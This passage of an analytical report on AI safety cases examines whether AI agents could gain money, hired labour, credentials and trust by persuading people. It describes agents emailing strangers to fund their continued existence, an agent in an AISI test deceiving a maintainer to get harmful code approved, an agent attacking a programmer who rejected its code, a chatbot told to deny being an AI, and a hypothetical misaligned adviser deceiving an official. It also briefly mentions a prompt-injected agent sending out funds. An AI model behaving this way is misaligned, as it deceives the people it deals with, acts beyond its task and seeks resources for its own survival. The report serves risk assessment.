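Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that £1 is a low stake and that large or recurring gifts might work differently. In September 2026, a median of 4.5 months after the donation experiment, they offered the participants a new £1 to divide and could no longer detect an effect from either the AI or the canvassers. This matters less to a model that needs money once than to a charity that wants regular donors, because the first gift has already been made.

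### AI fundraisers outside the laboratory

Several AI systems have asked the public for money, with varying amounts of human help. The most thoroughly documented case is the AI Village, a project in which several AI agents, each with its own computer, pursue a shared goal while anyone can watch. In 2025 the organisers told four agents to choose a charity and raise as much money as they could. Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap* reports that after 30 days, working about two hours a day, the agents had raised $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium.

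Humans helped the agents a great deal. Viewers gave them advice in a shared chat, though they also asked for help with holiday plans, and the organisers had to urge the agents to stop writing planning documents. When one agent couldn't work out why its thank-you email to donors had failed, a human explained that the agent had invented the address.

In April 2026 the organisers set the same goal for much more capable models, which raised $510 for Doctors Without Borders (MSF). Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, attributes the smaller total mainly to fewer people being excited to follow along, since viewers had been the main source of donations the year before. The organisers had closed the chat to humans, and the novelty of an AI fundraiser had worn off a little. The agents also faced a strict rule against unsolicited outreach, according to *$320 Raised for MSF!*, a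 post by one of them (gemini-3-1-pro, 2026), and had to request approval for such outreach through a tool the organisers built.

According to an AI-written summary in AI Digest's *Choose a charity and raise as much money as you can* (2026), the $510 came from 17 donors, an average of $30 each. The donors' notes suggest that many gave because the fundraisers were AIs. One wrote "You guys are precious!!" on the donation page, *AI Village Turns 1* (2026), which an agent had set up under the name Claude Opus 46 Model. Donations went straight to the charity, so neither drive left the agents with any money. The sums are some evidence of the size of a friendly audience, but very little evidence of how well the agents could persuade strangers.

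Truth Terminal, a chatbot that the AI researcher Andy Ayrey built and connected to an X account, obtained $50,000 of bitcoin for itself. In July 2024 it discussed its plans on X with the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who called its terms "acceptable" and asked for its bitcoin wallet address, as International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding* recounts. Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* (2024) dates the transfer to 9 July. Andreessen and his business partner Horowitz confirm the sum in *Truth Terminal* (2024) and call the chatbot autonomous.

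Ayrey told reporters that the bot wrote the tweets but that he filtered its replies before posting them. Protos reports that Ayrey admitted the bot is semi-autonomous and often relies on human discretion. The Defiant's *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts Its Own Memecoin* describes the money as a one-time grant. Andreessen, who is rich and follows AI closely, knew he was talking to a bot and gave it $50,000 after a conversation that Ayrey was screening. This is very different from an unknown program approaching an ordinary person.

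An anonymous developer then created a cryptocurrency called GOAT, Truth Terminal endorsed it, and the coin's total market value reached about $300 million. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2025) reports that the bot's own holding rose to over $1 million as the bot promoted the coin. That was a value on paper in a market driven mostly by excitement, and selling the whole holding quickly would probably have brought in less. Still, the first gift alone was fifty times $1,000, the most that the cyberattack template discussed in the previous section budgets for its four lowest tiers of attacker.

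In the third case, AI agents wrote to strangers to ask for small sums. In late July 2026 the company PawLogic launched iLands, a platform on which users create AI agents that work, trade and keep what they earn. PawLogic's *iLands launches* (2026) explains that agents use tokens (the units in which providers meter a model's use) to think, write and use tools, and go dormant when their balance runs out. By September the agents were emailing journalists and academics. Tangermann (2026), in *AI Has Learned to Panhandle*, counted more than a dozen such emails in six weeks at the news site Futurism. Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026) reports half a dozen in two days. According to the Russian-language article *Искусственный интеллект научился попрошайничать* (2026), the philosopher Jeff Sebo received about 30 within a few days, some asking to discuss AI consciousness and others for paid work.

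An agent calling itself Yun told Futurism in an email that it had been trying for two weeks to earn its "first $20" from outside the platform, and that its advertised service had received no orders in 26 days. It described looking for work as a matter of survival. Its profile picture appeared to show a child.

Koebler (2026), in *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide*, describes the agents as doing useless tasks and then begging for money. This fits the emails that included pleas, but many others were sales pitches. Jay, in *I Posted on Hacker News. Two AI Agents Emailed Me*, reprints one in which the agent offered a research brief for a flat $20, stated that it was an AI, and promised not to follow up. A buyer would have received the brief in return, so this is closer to trade than to a gift.

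It is unclear how much humans directed any of this. Kaixin Tang, the founder, apologised for the emails and said the company's check had found no platform instructions or human orchestration behind them. Tang was describing his own platform, and Tangermann could not independently verify his identity. Even if his account is accurate, humans created the agents, and PawLogic chose to make them stop working when their money ran out, which gave them an obvious reason to ask for money without being told to.

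Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, received a similar appeal from an agent to fund its continued existence. *This isn’t a Turing test scenario*, a Tom's Guide article relaying the story from the New York Times, mentions no payment.

### When asking for money pays

Whether a model could live on requests like these depends on a simple condition:

net gain per conversation = share who give × average gift − cost of reaching and talking to a person

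As an invented example, suppose that 2% of people give, the average gift is £10, and each conversation costs 15p. The model would gain 0.02 × £10 − £0.15 = £0.05 per conversation, or £50,000 per million conversations. It would break even if 1.5% of people gave, and lose £50,000 per million conversations if 1% gave.

The cost has two parts, and AI mainly reduces one of them, the cost of the conversation itself. A canvasser on £12 an hour costs £2 for a ten-minute conversation, so if each gift is £10, one person in five would have to give to cover the wage. The AI's side of a similar conversation is perhaps 1,500 words, which probably costs a few pence to generate. This saving matters more than the AI's threefold lead in the Save the Children experiment, because no realistic improvement in persuasion would raise a 2% giving rate enough to cover £2 per conversation.

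The cost of reaching people is harder to reduce. If writing and sending one message costs a tenth of a penny and one recipient in a hundred replies, each conversation costs 10p to start. Talking costs another 5p, which brings the total to the 15p in the example. If spam filters hide half of the messages, only one recipient in two hundred replies and each conversation costs 20p to start. The gain of 5p then becomes a loss of 5p, even though the model is just as persuasive as before.

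Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants £12 an hour, so ten minutes of a participant's time cost about £2, more than nine times the extra 21.3p that the AI raised from each person. This comparison isn't a fair test of fundraising, because fundraisers don't pay donors to listen. But the participants were there because they were paid, and the researchers didn't estimate how many would have talked to the AI for nothing. They note that conversations as long as theirs are hard to get outside a paid survey, and that for mass persuasion the number of people reached can matter more than how persuasive each message is.

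AppcoUK's fundraising for Save the Children raised an average of about £36.50 per donor. If gifts to a model were that size, only about 0.4% of the people it approached would need to give to cover a cost of 15p per person. But AppcoUK's donors gave to a known charity through professional fundraisers, and there is no comparable average for gifts to an AI.

Any such average would depend heavily on rare large gifts. If one person in a million gives £50,000, the average income per conversation rises by 5p, which is the whole profit in the invented example. Truth Terminal's income came almost entirely from one donor and one speculative craze. Someone estimating a model's likely income from a sample of a few hundred ordinary people would most likely miss donors like Andreessen and report that asking for money is unprofitable.

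### What the money would buy

Money is mostly useful to an AI agent for buying computing power. The smallest useful purchase is enough model use to keep one agent running. Build or die, a platform that gives AI agents wallets and lets them run until the money is gone, reports that one agent spent $11 a day on calls to Claude Sonnet and lasted less than a week. According to the maker's Product Hunt listing, *build or die*, more than 20 agents had launched and 13 of them had already run out of money.

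At $11 a day, an agent costs about $4,000 a year. If a pound is worth $1.30, the £50,000 in the example would pay for about 16 such agents for a year.

Renting the hardware to run a large model is much more expensive. Prices vary with the provider and the length of the contract, so the figures here are based on an assumed price of $3 an hour for one high-end chip. A server with eight of these chips would cost $24 an hour, or about $210,000 a year, and the £50,000 would pay for less than four months. To keep the server running all year, the model would need more than three million profitable conversations, or twice as many at twice the assumed price. Even so, the server would not be large by a frontier developer's standards.

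Agents have earned very little by comparison. The forum post *AI agents raised $2,000 for EA charities* calculates that the AI Village's 2025 total comes to $8.27 per agent-hour. The writer guessed that the agents had used up resources worth more than they raised. On the platform build or die, the agent featured on the site's page *Autonomous AI Agents with Real Budgets* had sold 49 calls to its service by day 26, which comes to 49 cents at the listed price of one cent per call. That agent was selling to other bots, so its income is not evidence about persuasion, but it does show how far most agents are from covering their own costs.

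Agents can also get computing power as a gift. According to PawLogic, a group of agents in the iLands trial that called itself Sanctuary pooled tokens to rescue members who were about to go dormant. When the company imposed a daily limit on transfers, the group started recording who owed what. The account comes from the company's launch publicity, and the tokens only moved between agents, so the group gained no computing power overall. It is still an example of agents getting computing power from others by asking or by being liked, and of a platform operator being able to restrict such gifts with one rule.

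### Why the returns might not grow

If each round of conversations brings in more than it costs, the model can spend the profit on a larger round. In the invented example, £15 buys 100 conversations and brings back £20 on average. A model that reinvested everything would go from £15 to £150,000, the cost of a million conversations, in about 32 rounds, or a little over seven months at one round a week.

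The calculation assumes that the agent survives the early rounds, which is doubtful. With 100 conversations in the first round and a 2% chance of a gift in each, there is a 13% chance that nobody gives and the agent loses everything. There is about a 40% chance that it gets at most one gift and ends the round with less money than it started with. An agent that starts with £1,500 hardly has this problem, so a single early grant like Truth Terminal's is more important than its size suggests.

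The example also assumes that the hundred-thousandth person is as easy to reach and as generous as the first. At one reply per hundred messages, a million conversations would require writing to 100 million people, more than the population of Britain. The people most willing to give to an AI will probably give early. The AI Village provides limited evidence of this, since its second fundraising drive had better agents than the first but raised about a quarter as much.

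Some people and systems try to stop these efforts. Reddit suspended one of the AI Village's agents as a bot in 2025. By the last day of that drive, both of the agents' Twitter accounts were suspended or inaccessible, according to an AI-written summary by AI Digest. PawLogic added an unsubscribe button after complaints. Losing an account hurts a fundraiser more than having a message blocked, because the agent also loses its followers.

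Spam filters may catch agents' emails less reliably than ordinary bulk mail. Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks spam, defines it as unsolicited bulk email. *When AI Kindness Feels Like Spam*, published by emailexpert, explains this as substantially similar messages sent at scale without the recipients' verifiable permission. An agent that researches each recipient, as the one that wrote to Jay evidently did, sends messages that aren't very similar to each other. Jay points out that personalising an email used to take someone a few minutes, which limited how many were sent.

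Refunds directly affect whether the condition is met. If donors take back a quarter of the money they give, the average conversation brings in 15p instead of 20p, and the profit disappears. People who find out that they gave to a program, or that the child in the photograph does not exist, might well ask for their money back.

An email that the security writer Bruce Schneier reprints in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* gives some idea of which obstacles matter most. The sender described itself as an AI agent with a wallet of $4.75, whose operator had given it 24 hours to reach $10. It reported that in 20 hours identity checks had never stopped it, because something else always stopped it first. Websites blocked it with tests for bots, or because of its internet address or the newness of its account. Payment services would have taken days to release any money. One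 marketplace for AI agents let it in without identification, but the only suitable job required a stake bigger than its whole wallet. Schneier concedes that the sender may not have been autonomous, and the list of obstacles is the agent's own report. Still, these obstacles are familiar, and they would slow a fundraiser as much as they slowed this agent. Most of them would trouble an agent less if it had months instead of a day, because accounts age and payments clear.

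Some of the barriers in these cases were choices by the models or their organisers. Two Claude models in the AI Village refused to tick a box declaring "I am not a robot", and the 2026 agents had to follow the rule on unsolicited outreach. A developer can cite such barriers as evidence that a model behaves well or that people have restricted it, but an inability claim requires evidence that the model couldn't raise money even if it behaved badly and had no restrictions.

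The agents also made ordinary business mistakes. For weeks in 2026, the AI Village's fundraisers thought they had beaten the previous year's record because they had mistaken the $232 raised on one page for that year's total, which was $1,984, as one of them acknowledged (gemini-3-1-pro, in *We Need ~$2,000 to Beat Last Year's AI Village Record!*). They learned the real figure only when an organiser told them. An agent that made a similar mistake in its own accounts could fail to notice that a campaign was losing money.

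### Can a model hold money?

Some inability claims make the simpler assumption that a model can't hold money even if someone offers it. This is mostly true of ordinary money, because a bank has to open the account, check who the customer is, and decide whether to let a payment through. Marino and Juels explain why cryptocurrency is different. A cryptocurrency address comes from a cryptographic key, which is a secret number, and any software that can generate and store the number can receive money at the address without approval from a bank or official. Developers of AI agents already sell tools that give agents wallets, and some tests of self-replication include setting one up.

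Accepting only cryptocurrency changes two terms in the break-even condition, in opposite directions. Nobody can normally reverse a cryptocurrency payment, so the refund problem largely goes away. But most people don't own cryptocurrency, so the agent will have far fewer possible donors. Andreessen was an unusually convenient donor because he already owned bitcoin and liked the idea.

Authorities keep some control where cryptocurrency meets the ordinary economy. Exchanges that swap it for dollars or pounds often have to identify their customers. With custodial wallets, a company keeps the key and can block its use. Companies that issue stablecoins, which are tied to the value of a currency such as the dollar, can freeze particular holdings. Marino and Juels think determined users can get around much of this. They argue that developers should treat access to cryptocurrency as a dangerous capability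 in itself, because acquiring it is virtually the same as acquiring resources.

An agent with money can buy computing power only from sellers who accept the currency it holds. Agents can already buy small amounts this way. *AI Agents as On-Chain Micro-Startups*, from the platform build or die, describes how agents there pay for model calls and computing directly from their wallets. But a company renting out hundreds of chips may well want a contract and a customer it can identify. The operator of a small platform can also close it, and build or die's first season is now offline.

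A model that persuades people to give it money may lose that money just as easily, to attackers or by mistake. Marino and Juels describe an agent called AIxbt that sent an attacker cryptocurrency worth $100,000 after the attacker slipped it a malicious command, and another agent that sent someone tokens worth $450,000 when the intended tip was $100.

A developer therefore can't assume that an agent that can run code and reach the internet has no way to receive money. The developer could check whether the agent controls a key that nobody else holds, and could stop it from sending payments. Beyond that, the claim that the model has no money depends on nobody choosing to send it any. The best experiment on whether people would do so used £1 gifts to a famous charity, and the largest gift on record went to a bot whose replies a human was checking.

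## Labour, credentials, trust and advocacy obtained by persuasion

A fundraiser can make up for a low success rate by approaching more people, because money from different donors can be added together. Credentials can't be combined this way, and a model that needs access to a power company gains nothing from a login to an unrelated business. Getting most resources other than money depends on whether one particular person, or one of a small group, will help.

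### Acting through the person who holds the credential

A model doesn't need a credential if someone who holds one acts for it. Suppose a supplier sells a chemical only to registered laboratories. The model can't register, and a developer could truthfully report that the model tried and failed. But if a chemist at a registered laboratory places the order because the model asked, the model never faces the registration check. The supplier's records will be accurate, since the chemist did place the order. Identity checks like those in RepliBench establish who is acting without showing whose idea it was.

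A model that persuades an employee to give away a password can use it until someone changes it, and the employee may see nothing of what happens next. If the model instead persuades the employee to do the work, the employee sees every request and can refuse any of them. If a plan needs ten actions and the employee has an independent 90% chance of agreeing to each, all ten happen only 35% of the time. The real figure may well be higher, since someone who has done nine favours will probably do a tenth. Employees also can't do more than their jobs allow, which for junior staff may not be much.

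A person who helps an AI agent carry out a plan may not understand it. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, a legal paper on AI agents that hire people, Krook (2026) imagines an agent dividing a crime into errands so ordinary that nobody doing one would suspect anything. Criminal law calls such a helper an innocent agent. In an old English case that Krook cites, a man gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she gave part of it to their child, who died. The court convicted the husband of murder and did not convict the wife.

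Hiding a plan's purpose from the people who help with it weakens one reason for expecting them to refuse, because fear of prison deters only those who suspect a crime. It also limits what the model can get from them, since people who must not understand the plan can only do tasks that each look harmless, and can't point out the plan's mistakes. An expert has to see a dangerous design to correct it, and may recognise what it is.

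### Hired labour

The simplest way for an AI agent to get a person to do something is to pay them. RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in February 2026, lets agents post paid jobs directly through software. It claims more than 787,000 profiles of people for hire, in over 100 countries. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) reports that in October 2026 someone was paid $70 to stand in a Budapest square for two hours with a sign reading "An AI hired me for this job". The sign was false, because a Hungarian artist trying out the platform had done the hiring.

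Alexander Liteplo, the founder, told Pérez Colomé that humans who run or use agents post most of the listings. Two audits roughly support him. In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) found that 99 of 303 listings from February had come through software channels instead of the website. People can use those channels too, although one account posted 20 jobs a median of 28 seconds apart, which is hard to do by hand. In *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) found that 72 of 779 job listings on 31 May carried a label naming an agent or bot. These came from only 20 displayed names, and nobody outside the platform can verify the labels. In the February data, 300 of the 303 listings were labelled "human", including all 99 that came through software channels. A worker therefore can't reliably tell whether the employer is an AI.

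Many people apply, but few jobs are completed. The median listing in February drew 29 applications, but requesters had filled fewer than 3% of the places. In YeckehZaare's snapshot, they had cancelled 404 of the 779.

At least one AI agent has hired people for proper jobs. Andon Labs, a company that has AI agents run real businesses, opened a shop in San Francisco this year. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the owners gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff. It also got their schedules wrong and placed large orders that the shop didn't need. According to Fortune (2026), Andon Labs itself employs the two full-time workers and guarantees their pay.

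Andon Labs supplied the money, the premises and a legally recognised employer, and the agent did the recruiting. This is good evidence that current agents can recruit people once they have those things, but no evidence that an agent could get them by itself. Krook makes a similar point about ordinary labour platforms, where an agent needs a user's card details or login before it can hire anyone.

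Whether a model can get paid labour therefore depends mostly on whether it has money. Mehta and Deshkumar found a median price of $25 per worker, so the $50,000 that Truth Terminal received would pay for 2,000 workers. A developer whose test already gives the model money should let the model spend it on hiring people, and doesn't need a separate estimate of how well the model persuades workers.

Some credentials can also be rented. Eight of the February listings were for opening accounts for the requester, and four were for standing in for another person professionally. One of the account listings drew 87 applications. Humans probably wrote most of these listings, but an agent could post the same thing. Most adults can open the kinds of accounts requested, so the listings don't show that anyone would rent out a login that is hard to get.

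There is much less evidence about persuaded labour, which is work that people do without pay because the model convinced them to. The AI Village's viewers gave its agents free advice, but they had already come to watch the agents. Some work falls between paid and persuaded, because the worker expects pay that never arrives. One of the two researchers behind the February audit applied for a small job on RentAHuman, did it, and sent proof, but the requester never accepted the application or paid. Of the 37 listings that requesters had marked as completed, 35 showed no filled places. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that some requesters collect work from applicants and disappear, although a requester who closed an old listing would leave the same record. A requester who takes work this way is persuading people dishonestly and needs no money to do it. The method probably doesn't work for long, because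 the workers find out.

Krook offers a more alarming example from the English courts. In December 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail told his companion on the chatbot app Replika that he planned to kill the Queen, and the chatbot called this wise. Police arrested him with a crossbow in the grounds of a royal residence, and the judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason he had acted. Krook takes this and similar cases as a sign that language models can bring people into crimes. Chail brought the plan to the chatbot, though, and I think these cases show only that a chatbot that agrees with whatever its users propose will encourage them in plans they already have. Recruiting someone for a plan they didn't bring is harder, and these cases are not evidence that chatbots can do it.

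### Trust built over a week

People rarely entrust anything valuable to a stranger after a ten-minute chat, so experiments on trust have to last longer. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, studied romance-baiting, a fraud in which criminals befriend someone online over weeks or months and then steer them into a fake investment. They interviewed 145 insiders, many of whom had been trafficked into the work. In one organisation they mapped, 87% of the staff did the chatting. They ran an experiment to find out whether an AI could do the chatting as well.

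For a week, 22 volunteers each exchanged text messages with an AI agent and a university employee, believing that both were people. On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. About ten volunteers (46%) did so for the AI and about four (18%) for the human. The volunteers also trusted the AI more, rating it 3.78 out of 5 against 3.31 for the human, according to Mail.ru, a Russian site relaying a Wired article. They sent the AI 70% to 80% of their messages.

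With so few people, the AI's true rate could plausibly be from 27% to 65%, and the human's from 7% to 39%. The paper's p-value of 0.007 is for the trust scores. For the installations, a standard paired test would give a p-value between 0.03 and 0.18, depending on how many volunteers installed both apps. Another ten people enrolled but left before the end, for reasons that Gressel and colleagues consider unrelated to the study. If all ten would have refused both requests, the rates fall to 31% for the AI and 13% for the human.

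The comparison with the human has further problems. The human recommended a puzzle app and the AI a productivity app, each under a different pretext, and some people would install one but not the other whoever recommended it. Mail.ru calls the human partner an expert in romance scams, but Gressel and colleagues describe university staff who had six hours' training and did the chatting as part of their regular duties. The researchers expect that real scammers would do better.

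For an inability claim, the AI's 46% matters more than how it compares with the human's result. Even if the human had persuaded 60% of the volunteers, the AI's result would be just as relevant to a developer who assumes that nobody would do what a model asks.

The app is a small example of acting through a credential holder, since the volunteers had authority over their own phones and the AI did not. But they risked little by installing it, and nobody else had to approve. Many employers stop their staff from installing software, which blocks this route. Gressel and colleagues warn that their compliance rates do not predict how many people would hand over money. They also told the volunteers to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, so the AI never had to get anyone's attention, much like the AI in the donation experiment.

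The agent mainly ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. Anthropic told Wired that the study does not reflect its current safeguards. The agent had instructions to deny being an AI, and in a separate check of three models from that period, all three denied it every time. Mail.ru reports that among newer models, Claude Opus 5 and ChatGPT 5.5 admitted to being AI in response to certain questions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro never did. Newer models are probably also better at conversation, so the study's result could be too high or too low for current models. Admitting to being an AI is evidence of good behaviour, but it doesn't show that a model would be unable to deceive people.

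The interviews also suggest that trust can be transferred. In the scam organisations, junior workers build the relationship and then pass the victim to senior staff, who ask for the money. Something similar happens when a developer replaces the model behind a chatbot. Users keep talking to a product with the same name and often the same memory of their earlier conversations, so the new model starts with the trust they had in the old one. An evaluation that pairs the new model with people new to the product would miss this.

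### A maintainer who refused

The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes a July test in which an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert harmful code into a public open-source project. Anyone can propose a change to such a project, but a maintainer has to approve it. The agent used deception to press a real maintainer to approve its change, and the maintainer refused. AISI has found no real-world harm from the incident.

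The agent lacked the authority to approve the code, so it turned to somebody who had it. Nobody had told it to deceive people. AISI says the agent was trying to complete its assigned cyber challenge.

AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. Most belonged to one sustained line of activity by a single agent, so 10 in 122 is a poor estimate of how often agents behave like this. The conditions were also permissive, since the agents had open internet access and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the rules. AISI can't yet say when the agent understood its targets were real, and has no clear indication of similar activity outside testing.

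The incident provides one data point on whether persuasion works, and it was a refusal. AISI warns that in several of the cases the margin was narrow and depended more on "human vigilance" than on any technical barrier. Krook mentions an agent that published a personal attack on another programmer after he rejected its code, though this is closer to coercion than persuasion.

These refusals are less reassuring the more people the agent could have asked instead. A careful maintainer stops a plan that needs one particular project, but if any of several thousand widely used projects would do, the agent needs only one careless maintainer.

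### Why averages mislead

Most persuasion experiments report an average effect. An average shift of a few points on a 100-point scale could mean that everyone moved slightly, or that a few people changed their minds completely and the rest didn't move. The difference may hardly matter for raising money or winning votes. It is most of what matters for obtaining a credential, because a model needs one person to agree, and making a hundred people slightly more sympathetic doesn't help.

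Suppose that each of n people would agree to a request with probability p, and that they decide independently. Each refuses with probability 1 − p, so all of them refuse with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one agrees is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose each person a model asks has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of agreeing. If 10,000 people hold what the model needs and it asks them all, the chance that at least one agrees is 63%. If only 200 people hold it, the chance is 2%, though the model is just as persuasive. To reach 63% with the group of 200, it would need to persuade about 1 person in 200, which is 50 times as many.

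Evaluators can't easily measure a probability as small as 1 in 10,000. The four experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues involved 6,923 people, which is large for the field. If p were 1 in 10,000 and all of them had received the request that matters, there would be an even chance that every one refused. To rule out a rate that high with 95% confidence, evaluators would need about 30,000 refusals in a row. The group of 200 is too small for such a test.

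That group's p could also be very different from the public's. People who hold rare credentials have often had security training, and their employers may have vetted them, which should lower p. But a model that works alongside them has months with each person, compared with a week in the trust study, which could raise p. Nobody has measured either effect for a dangerous request.

The formula's result also depends on the assumption that people decide independently. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the model has found an approach that works on one person in 100, and a 99% chance that its approach works on nobody. The average p is still 1 in 10,000, but the chance of at least one agreement falls from 63% to 1% among 10,000 people, and from 2% to about 0.9% among 200. If the approach does work, about 100 of the 10,000 people agree. When people share a weakness, the model is therefore less likely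 to find any accomplice but more likely to find many. Assuming independence overstates the risk if the harm needs one accomplice, and can greatly understate it if the harm needs several.

### Checks that still apply

Order screening examines what is being ordered, so it can work even when the customer is legitimate. For example, companies that make DNA to order often compare the requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms. A biologist whom a model had persuaded to place an order would pass any check on the customer, but the company could still catch a dangerous sequence.

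The labour platforms had little protection of this kind. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple screening rules and applied them to their 303 listings. The rules flagged 52, only one of which was harmless. The rules would probably do worse on new listings, because Mehta and Deshkumar had read and classified these ones before writing them. They also acknowledge that a careful poster could reword a request to avoid the rules. In YeckehZaare's snapshot of RentAHuman, 31% of listings asked for proof of the worker's identity, which protects the requester but doesn't tell the worker who the requester is.

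Dual sign-off requires two people to approve an action. If both decided independently, the 2% chance for the group of 200 would fall to about 2 in a million. Colleagues are rarely that independent, because the second person usually has some trust in the first. If the second person approves one in ten of the bad requests the first has approved, the chance is 0.2%. If the second approves all of them, it is still 2%. Open-source code review is a weaker version of this safeguard, since one party proposes a change and another approves it. In AISI's case the agent proposed the change, so only one human was involved.

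People also warn each other. Suppose the model asks one person at a time, and one refusal in a thousand leads to a warning that reaches everyone else. With 10,000 people to ask, the chance of getting an agreement falls from 63% without warnings to 9% with them. With 200 people it hardly changes, because the model has usually finished asking before anyone gives a warning. A model could avoid this by writing to everyone on the same afternoon, but a mass request is easier to notice. When the agents on iLands emailed journalists, the journalists published the emails within weeks.

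A developer who cites any of these checks needs evidence that suppliers, employers and platforms actually perform them.

### Campaigns on a model's behalf

People who don't control what a model needs can still help it by putting pressure on those who do. In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some because they had come to regard GPT-4o as a friend. Within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. The protests kept it in ChatGPT for about six more months, until OpenAI retired it in February 2026.

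No public evidence shows that GPT-4o sought any of this. Users organised the campaign because they missed a product they liked. Some may have asked GPT-4o to help write their posts, but then the initiative was theirs. The episode is evidence that people's attachment to a model can change a company's decision about which models get computing power and access to users. It also suggests that the assumption that a model has no allies could be false even if the model never tried to win any. But OpenAI had a commercial reason to agree, since the people asking were its customers, some of them paying. Restoring a familiar chatbot is also a much smaller concession than handing over a credential.

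The more serious worry is about officials. The forum post *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a hypothetical politician who has long relied on a very capable AI adviser. The AI has been right about most things, including some that the politician doubted. It then falsely claims that a longtime human adviser is working against the politician. The politician has no particular reason to treat this claim differently from the many surprising ones that turned out to be true.

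The post answers three objections. The first is that governments will be slow to adopt AI. The post responds that they already use it, citing the January 2026 announcement that Grok would operate inside the Pentagon's network. The second is that people resist beliefs they have reasons to reject. The post argues that a useful adviser gives them a general reason to believe what it says, whatever the particular claim. The third is that the truth will come out. The post responds that people often keep false beliefs when others correct them, and that the AI may be deciding which corrections the official sees.

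The second reply is the strongest because it requires no special rhetorical skill. The first shows only that officials use AI, and an official who has a chatbot summarise bills has not handed over any judgement. The third uses the example of tobacco executives who kept insisting that smoking was safe. They had a lot of money at stake, so they are better evidence that people believe what suits them than that correction fails in general.

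The post is an argument and contains no experiment. It assumes that the AI is trying hard to deceive, that different models cooperate with one another, and that AIs outperform people at every remote job, which current models do not. It first considers a world without mitigations. It claims only that such an AI could persuade most people of something "slightly crazy". An official who holds such a belief can do a lot of damage, but many official decisions also require the agreement of colleagues, lawyers or a legislature.

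That protection depends on the colleagues forming their own views. In the post's scenario, the politician checks the claim against a remark by the chief of staff, a think tank's report and a flood of emails from constituents. All point the same way, and most trace back to the same AI. The post suggests using competing AIs to check each other and avoiding large shared memory banks, which copies of one AI could use to coordinate across a government. Without such measures, a second signature may add very little. If both officials asked the same model before signing, it could use the same false evidence to convince each of them, and each would find that the other agrees.

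## Why the claims may fail together

An inability claim may assume that a model lacks several resources, such as credentials and money. If the model can ask people for all of them, its chances of getting each one are linked, because they all depend on how persuasive it is. A developer who treats those chances as independent will underestimate the risk if a harmful plan needs every resource, and overestimate it if any one of several routes would be enough.

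Nobody has measured the probabilities that matter here, so every number in the worked examples is illustrative.

### Independence and conditional probability

The marginal probability of an event is its probability regardless of whether other events happen. Its conditional probability is its probability given that another event has happened. Two events are independent if these probabilities are equal, so that learning that one has happened does not change an assessor's estimate of the other. Successive coin tosses are independent. If two neighbouring towns each have rain on one day in four, however, it rains in both on far more than the one day in sixteen that independence would imply, because the same clouds pass over both.

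To find the probability that two things both happen, multiply the probability of one by the conditional probability of the other:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

Multiplying the two marginal probabilities gives the same answer only if A and B are independent.

Safety cases seldom contain such a calculation. Balesni and colleagues observe that evaluators usually don't assign explicit probabilities in capability evaluations, and expect any numbers from current methods to be badly calibrated. Goemans and colleagues state their risk threshold in words for a similar reason. But an assessor can make the same mistake in words. Someone who dismisses a plan as negligible because the model would need money, a laboratory, a licence and an accomplice, each of them unlikely, is implicitly multiplying those probabilities.

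### Four resources and one persuasive model

Suppose a plan needs money, computing power, skilled labour and a credential, and assessors put the model's chance of obtaining each at 0.1. If the four are independent, the model's chance of obtaining all of them is 0.1⁴, or one in ten thousand.

Now suppose the assessors are unsure how persuasive the model is. They think there is a 0.08 chance that it is highly persuasive, in which case it would obtain each resource with probability 0.8. If it isn't, it would obtain each with probability of about 0.039. The marginal probability of each resource is still 0.1:

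0.08 × 0.8 + 0.92 × 0.039 ≈ 0.1

Anyone who checked the four estimates one at a time would find nothing wrong with them. But the probability of obtaining all four is now

0.08 × 0.8⁴ + 0.92 × 0.039⁴ ≈ 0.033

This is about 330 times higher than the figure under independence. Nearly all of it comes from the case where the model is highly persuasive, and the other case adds about two in a million.

Taking the resources in order helps show why. The model obtains the first with probability 0.1. If it succeeds, the assessors should raise their probability that it is highly persuasive from 0.08 to 0.64, because a highly persuasive model accounts for 0.064 of the 0.1. Its chance of obtaining the second resource is then 0.53. If it keeps succeeding, its chance is 0.78 for the third and 0.80 for the fourth, since a model that has already obtained two or three resources through persuasion is almost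 certainly highly persuasive. Multiplying 0.1 × 0.53 × 0.78 × 0.80 gives 0.033 again.

The difference is large enough to change a decision. Clymer and colleagues gave 0.1% (0.001) over the deployment period as an example of an acceptable probability of catastrophe. If the model had the skill and inclination to carry out the rest of the plan, 0.0001 would be a tenth of that threshold and 0.033 would be more than thirty times it.

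*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) makes a similar calculation about protective layers. If ten safety techniques each have a 0.1 chance of failing, the chance that they all fail together is 0.0000000001 if the failures are independent and 0.1 if they are perfectly correlated. The paper compares seven safety techniques with seven conditions under which they might fail, and tentatively concludes that many of the conditions affect several techniques. Its analysis is theoretical and concerns training methods, not missing resources. But a missing resource works like a protective layer, because the plan fails if the model lacks any one of the four.

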